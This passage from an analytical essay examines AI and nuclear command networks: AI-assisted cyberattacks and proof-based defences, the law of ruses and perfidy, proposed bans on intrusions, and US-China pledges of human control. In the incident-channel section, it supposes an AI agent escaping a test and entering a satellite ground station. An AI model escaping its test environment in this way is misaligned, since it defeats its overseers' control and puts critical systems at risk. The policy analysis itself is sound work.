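AISI's tests also begin with the attacker already inside the network, and getting inside may be the hardest part of attacking an isolated military system. The tests are more relevant to the companies that supply such systems, whose networks are probably more like Zero Energy. An AI that could break into a contractor for a few hundred dollars might shorten the years of preparation a supply-chain attack requires, but the attacker would still have to get altered parts or software through the military's checks.

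These abilities will probably spread. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the latest advances as quickly.

So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software companies were finding. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that used new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A well-maintained nuclear network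 should have fewer old weaknesses than an ordinary company's, but an ageing one may have many.

AI also helps defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing flaws it had found. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of errors, whereas testing checks only selected cases. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years proving the core of one secure operating system, seL4. This method would suit NC3, because a government controls the software and can take its time checking it.

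The proofs cover only the properties that engineers specify, and some apply only to inputs up to a set size. They do not prevent an intruder from using a stolen password. They are also little help against false data in the correct format, since even a perfectly verified program would display a false missile if a spoofed sensor reported one.

Experts disagree about which side AI will favour. According to RAND's 2026 study of future warfare, AI should help defenders by producing software with fewer flaws. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers would benefit more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Both could be right if AI helps attackers first and defenders later. An attacker can use a new model at once, while a military has to test and install repairs in systems that must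 never fail. In that case, nuclear networks may be most exposed in the years before their owners replace or verify the old software.

AI could also affect a crisis without anyone breaking into NC3. A government whose models defeat every test network may overestimate its chances against a real one, as the players in the war game seemed to do. After reading about the same tests, its opponent may trust its own network less and give more people the authority to launch.

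## Legal limits and proposed agreements

The law of armed conflict permits most of the deceptions described so far, including decoys that hide nuclear missiles. No treaty specifically forbids governments from hacking each other's nuclear command networks, so restraint depends on new agreements or each government's caution.

### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separates lawful from unlawful deception. A *ruse* is lawful and misleads the enemy about military facts, such as where a tank is. *Perfidy* means leading the enemy to believe that the law of armed conflict protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. The classic case is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy.

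The United States has not ratified the Protocol and reads the rule more narrowly. According to its Law of War Manual, quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, feigning protection to capture enemy soldiers may be lawful.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, including decoys, camouflage, mock operations and misinformation. An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse because it can trick an enemy into wasting a missile without abusing a legal protection. A false tank inserted into the enemy's targeting display would normally be lawful for the same reason.

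Faking a hospital signal is unlawful, and it gives the enemy a reason to doubt real ones. A missile unit commits perfidy if it transmits the signal reserved for medical units and then kills enemy soldiers who held their fire. If it uses the signal only to hide, it may not commit perfidy, but it still breaks Article 38, which bans improper use of the red cross and other protective signs and signals. CCDCOE's *Cyber deception during armed conflict* applies both prohibitions to a hypothetical cyber campaign.

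Some deceptions come close to perfidy, such as Posey and Zesinger's armed drone disguised as a cargo plane. Imitating a military cargo plane is probably a lawful ruse, because the enemy is allowed to shoot one down. Imitating a civilian one in order to attack looks like perfidy, because the Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* lists feigning civilian status as an example. The same problem could arise for a mobile missile launcher disguised as a civilian lorry.

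Article 37 concerns betraying an adversary's confidence, and it is debatable whether a targeting program that automatically skips hospitals can have confidence in this sense. Article 38 avoids this problem because it bans the misuse of protective emblems and signals, whether a person or a program is deceived.

### When deceived forces hit civilians

Suppose an army's hackers alter the enemy's data so that an apartment building appears to be the army's headquarters, and enemy artillery destroys the building, killing civilians. This is not perfidy, because the army did not feign protected status. But the law is unclear on whether the army shares responsibility for the deaths with the enemy's artillery commanders.

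Gary Corn, a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, examined this problem in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, published on the legal blog Opinio Juris in July 2026. He discusses it in relation to AI systems that deceive enemy sensors, which he, like Geist, calls "fog of war machines". He points out that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists, nicknamed Ruperts, over several inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches.

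One possible test of responsibility for a hacked weapon is control. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, an expert guide to the law of armed conflict, a person who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, in proportion to how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who steers an enemy missile into an apartment building would be responsible. If the hacker only disrupts the missile's guidance and it crashes, responsibility is much harder to assign, and according to the manual, assigning it may be impossible when both sides are fighting for control.

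The case of the false headquarters is harder still, because the enemy kept control of its guns and decided to fire. Corn doubts that corrupting a decision amounts to controlling the weapon. He also warns that treating it as control could relieve the side that fires of its duty to check its target.

The Oslo Manual's test of whether the deceiver could have foreseen the harm seems to fit the example better. The hackers chose the false position and could have chosen an empty field. Holding them responsible need not excuse the artillery's commanders, since Article 57 of the Protocol requires both sides to take constant care to spare civilians. The Ruperts are a harder case because the Allies could foresee fighting near the dummies but not which houses it would damage.

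AI could make harm easier to cause and harder to foresee. If a fog-of-war machine tried thousands of decoy arrangements and kept the most confusing one, it might place decoys among houses unless its operators had ruled that out. Corn leaves open what precautions the users of such machines must take, and asks how far the other side must go to ensure that its targeting software and data are reliable.

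### Proposals to leave nuclear networks alone

These rules do little to protect NC3, because a nuclear command post is a military target in wartime and international law has no general ban on peacetime spying. Several specialists have therefore proposed separate limits on cyber operations against these systems.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that nuclear powers agree not to intrude into each other's nuclear command systems. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton recommended that governments limit their own risky cyber operations without waiting for others to do so, and that they agree on shared norms of behaviour. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), by George Perkovich, Lyu Jinghua and others, examines how the United States and China could reduce the danger from such operations.

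The main objection is that spying and sabotage begin with the same access, and neither side can easily verify that the other has kept out. Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show that a government has no hidden access to a foreign network. Opening the network to foreign inspectors would also show them how to attack it.

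A ban on all intrusions, including spying, would partly answer the objection. Any foreign software in the network would break the agreement, so the victim would not have to work out what the intruder intended. But governments would lose intelligence that might reassure them in a crisis, and some would probably cheat to keep it.

Each country can also search its own network. If it had a 1 in 5 chance each year of finding a particular intrusion, its chance of finding it within five years would be:

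1 − 0.8⁵ = about 67 per cent

A government that wanted the agreement to last might not take that risk. But a third of such intrusions would go undetected, and Gartzke and Lindsay consider those the most dangerous. The victim would also have to identify the intruder, and another country could plant evidence to break up the agreement.

Acton's first approach needs no verification. A government might stay out of an opponent's NC3 for its own safety, because an opponent that found an intrusion might let more of its officers launch weapons. The government could at least require approval from its most senior leaders for any such operation. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that had such an attack used it, which suggests the temptation would be strong.

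Any agreement would also have to define the networks it covers. One limited to purely nuclear systems would be easier to reach but would do less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because it would leave out satellites and ground stations that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the systems most likely to come under attack in a conventional war. If the agreement covered these shared systems, each side would have to spare sensors that help the other sink its ships. Each might also suspect the other of adding nuclear duties to conventional equipment to shield that equipment from attack.

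### What governments have accepted

Governments have not publicly accepted a ban of this kind. They have made several weaker commitments about AI, human control and communication:

| Date | Commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi: humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written in statements about the meeting |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly: humans must control and oversee NC3 | Written, but not binding |
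| September 2026 | United States and China: an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written in both governments' statements |
| September 2026 | US and Chinese armed forces: a memorandum on crisis communication | Written intention to conclude one |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi: humans will be involved in military decisions made with AI | Oral account by a US official |

The UN resolution quotes the 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was political, had no means of enforcement, and covered only that decision.

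The resolution itself, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further. It demands human control and oversight of NC3 as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in NC3, and Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves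 first.

These votes show that the nuclear powers did not want the General Assembly to set the terms. They do not show that these governments want machines to launch weapons, since the resolution quotes a British and French policy of keeping humans in control. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation feared a first step towards centralised global control of the technology.

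The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other directly. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

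Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officers from both sides discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November, and disagreements within the US administration were slowing progress, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profile*.

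The evidence for the newest commitment is weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI when they met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets, but the second might not.

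Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Xi had already told Trump in September that AI should remain "always under human control", according to China's account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Bessent's account is therefore plausible, but one official's spoken summary does not bind either government to exact wording.

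### Human control and false information

A promise of human control determines who makes a decision, but that person may still have false information. Human officers nearly boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, and human crews started bomber engines in June 1980. A president with sole authority to order a launch has full control in this sense, even if an intruder has falsified every screen in the command centre.

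Human control still prevents a faulty program from launching weapons directly, and it gives people a chance to notice that a warning makes no sense, as Petrov did. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should want its adversaries to keep humans in control, even if it distrusts those humans, because a fully autonomous system might be worse. But people who have come to rely on a machine's advice may not notice when a warning makes no sense.

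The commitments differ in scope. The Biden–Xi statement would allow AI to produce the warning, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The British and French policy covers all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions", which should include warning. The UN resolution covers the whole of NC3, and its preamble mentions intrusion, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments".

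None of these texts explains what a human must be able to see or check. RSIS notes that governments still have to define control and oversight. One useful definition would require officers to see the original sensor readings and to have a second source that the same intruder could not reach. A government could adopt that rule on its own, without revealing how its network works.

### What an incident channel could add

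A channel to the other government could help after an intrusion because it is a source of information outside the victim's own network, but a simple denial would be very weak evidence. In the earlier crisis example, staff who thought an attack and an intrusion equally likely were left with a 50 per cent chance of attack after two alarms. If they telephoned the other side, an innocent government would deny launching missiles, but so would a guilty one that wanted to gain time, so the estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

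A message with details that the staff could check would be worth more. The other government might report that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test and entered a satellite ground station, and say where to find the software. Suppose the staff would expect such a message in 60 per cent of cases without an attack, and in 5 per cent of cases with one, as a cover story:

chance of attack = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6) = about 8 per cent

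These numbers are invented, and few governments would confess to hacking a nuclear network during a crisis, though they might find it easier to report an accident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent has described the channel as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own AI models. Such a warning would be most useful days before any alarm, while engineers still had time to remove the software.

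Even an honest government might be unable to explain what happened. Fujimoto and Benz point out that countries normally resolve misunderstandings by presenting evidence, but that AI failures are hard to explain and developers cannot promise that they will not recur. An intruder might also imitate the other side's officials, so both governments would need a way to authenticate messages without relying on a familiar voice.

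EconoTimes adds that the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each country to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever these events could create such a risk. Under such a rule, a country could report tampering with its warning network without accusing anyone, and the other side would learn why its opponent was nervous. The published US and Chinese statements contain no comparable duty, and it is unclear whether an intrusion by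 human hackers would count as an AI incident.
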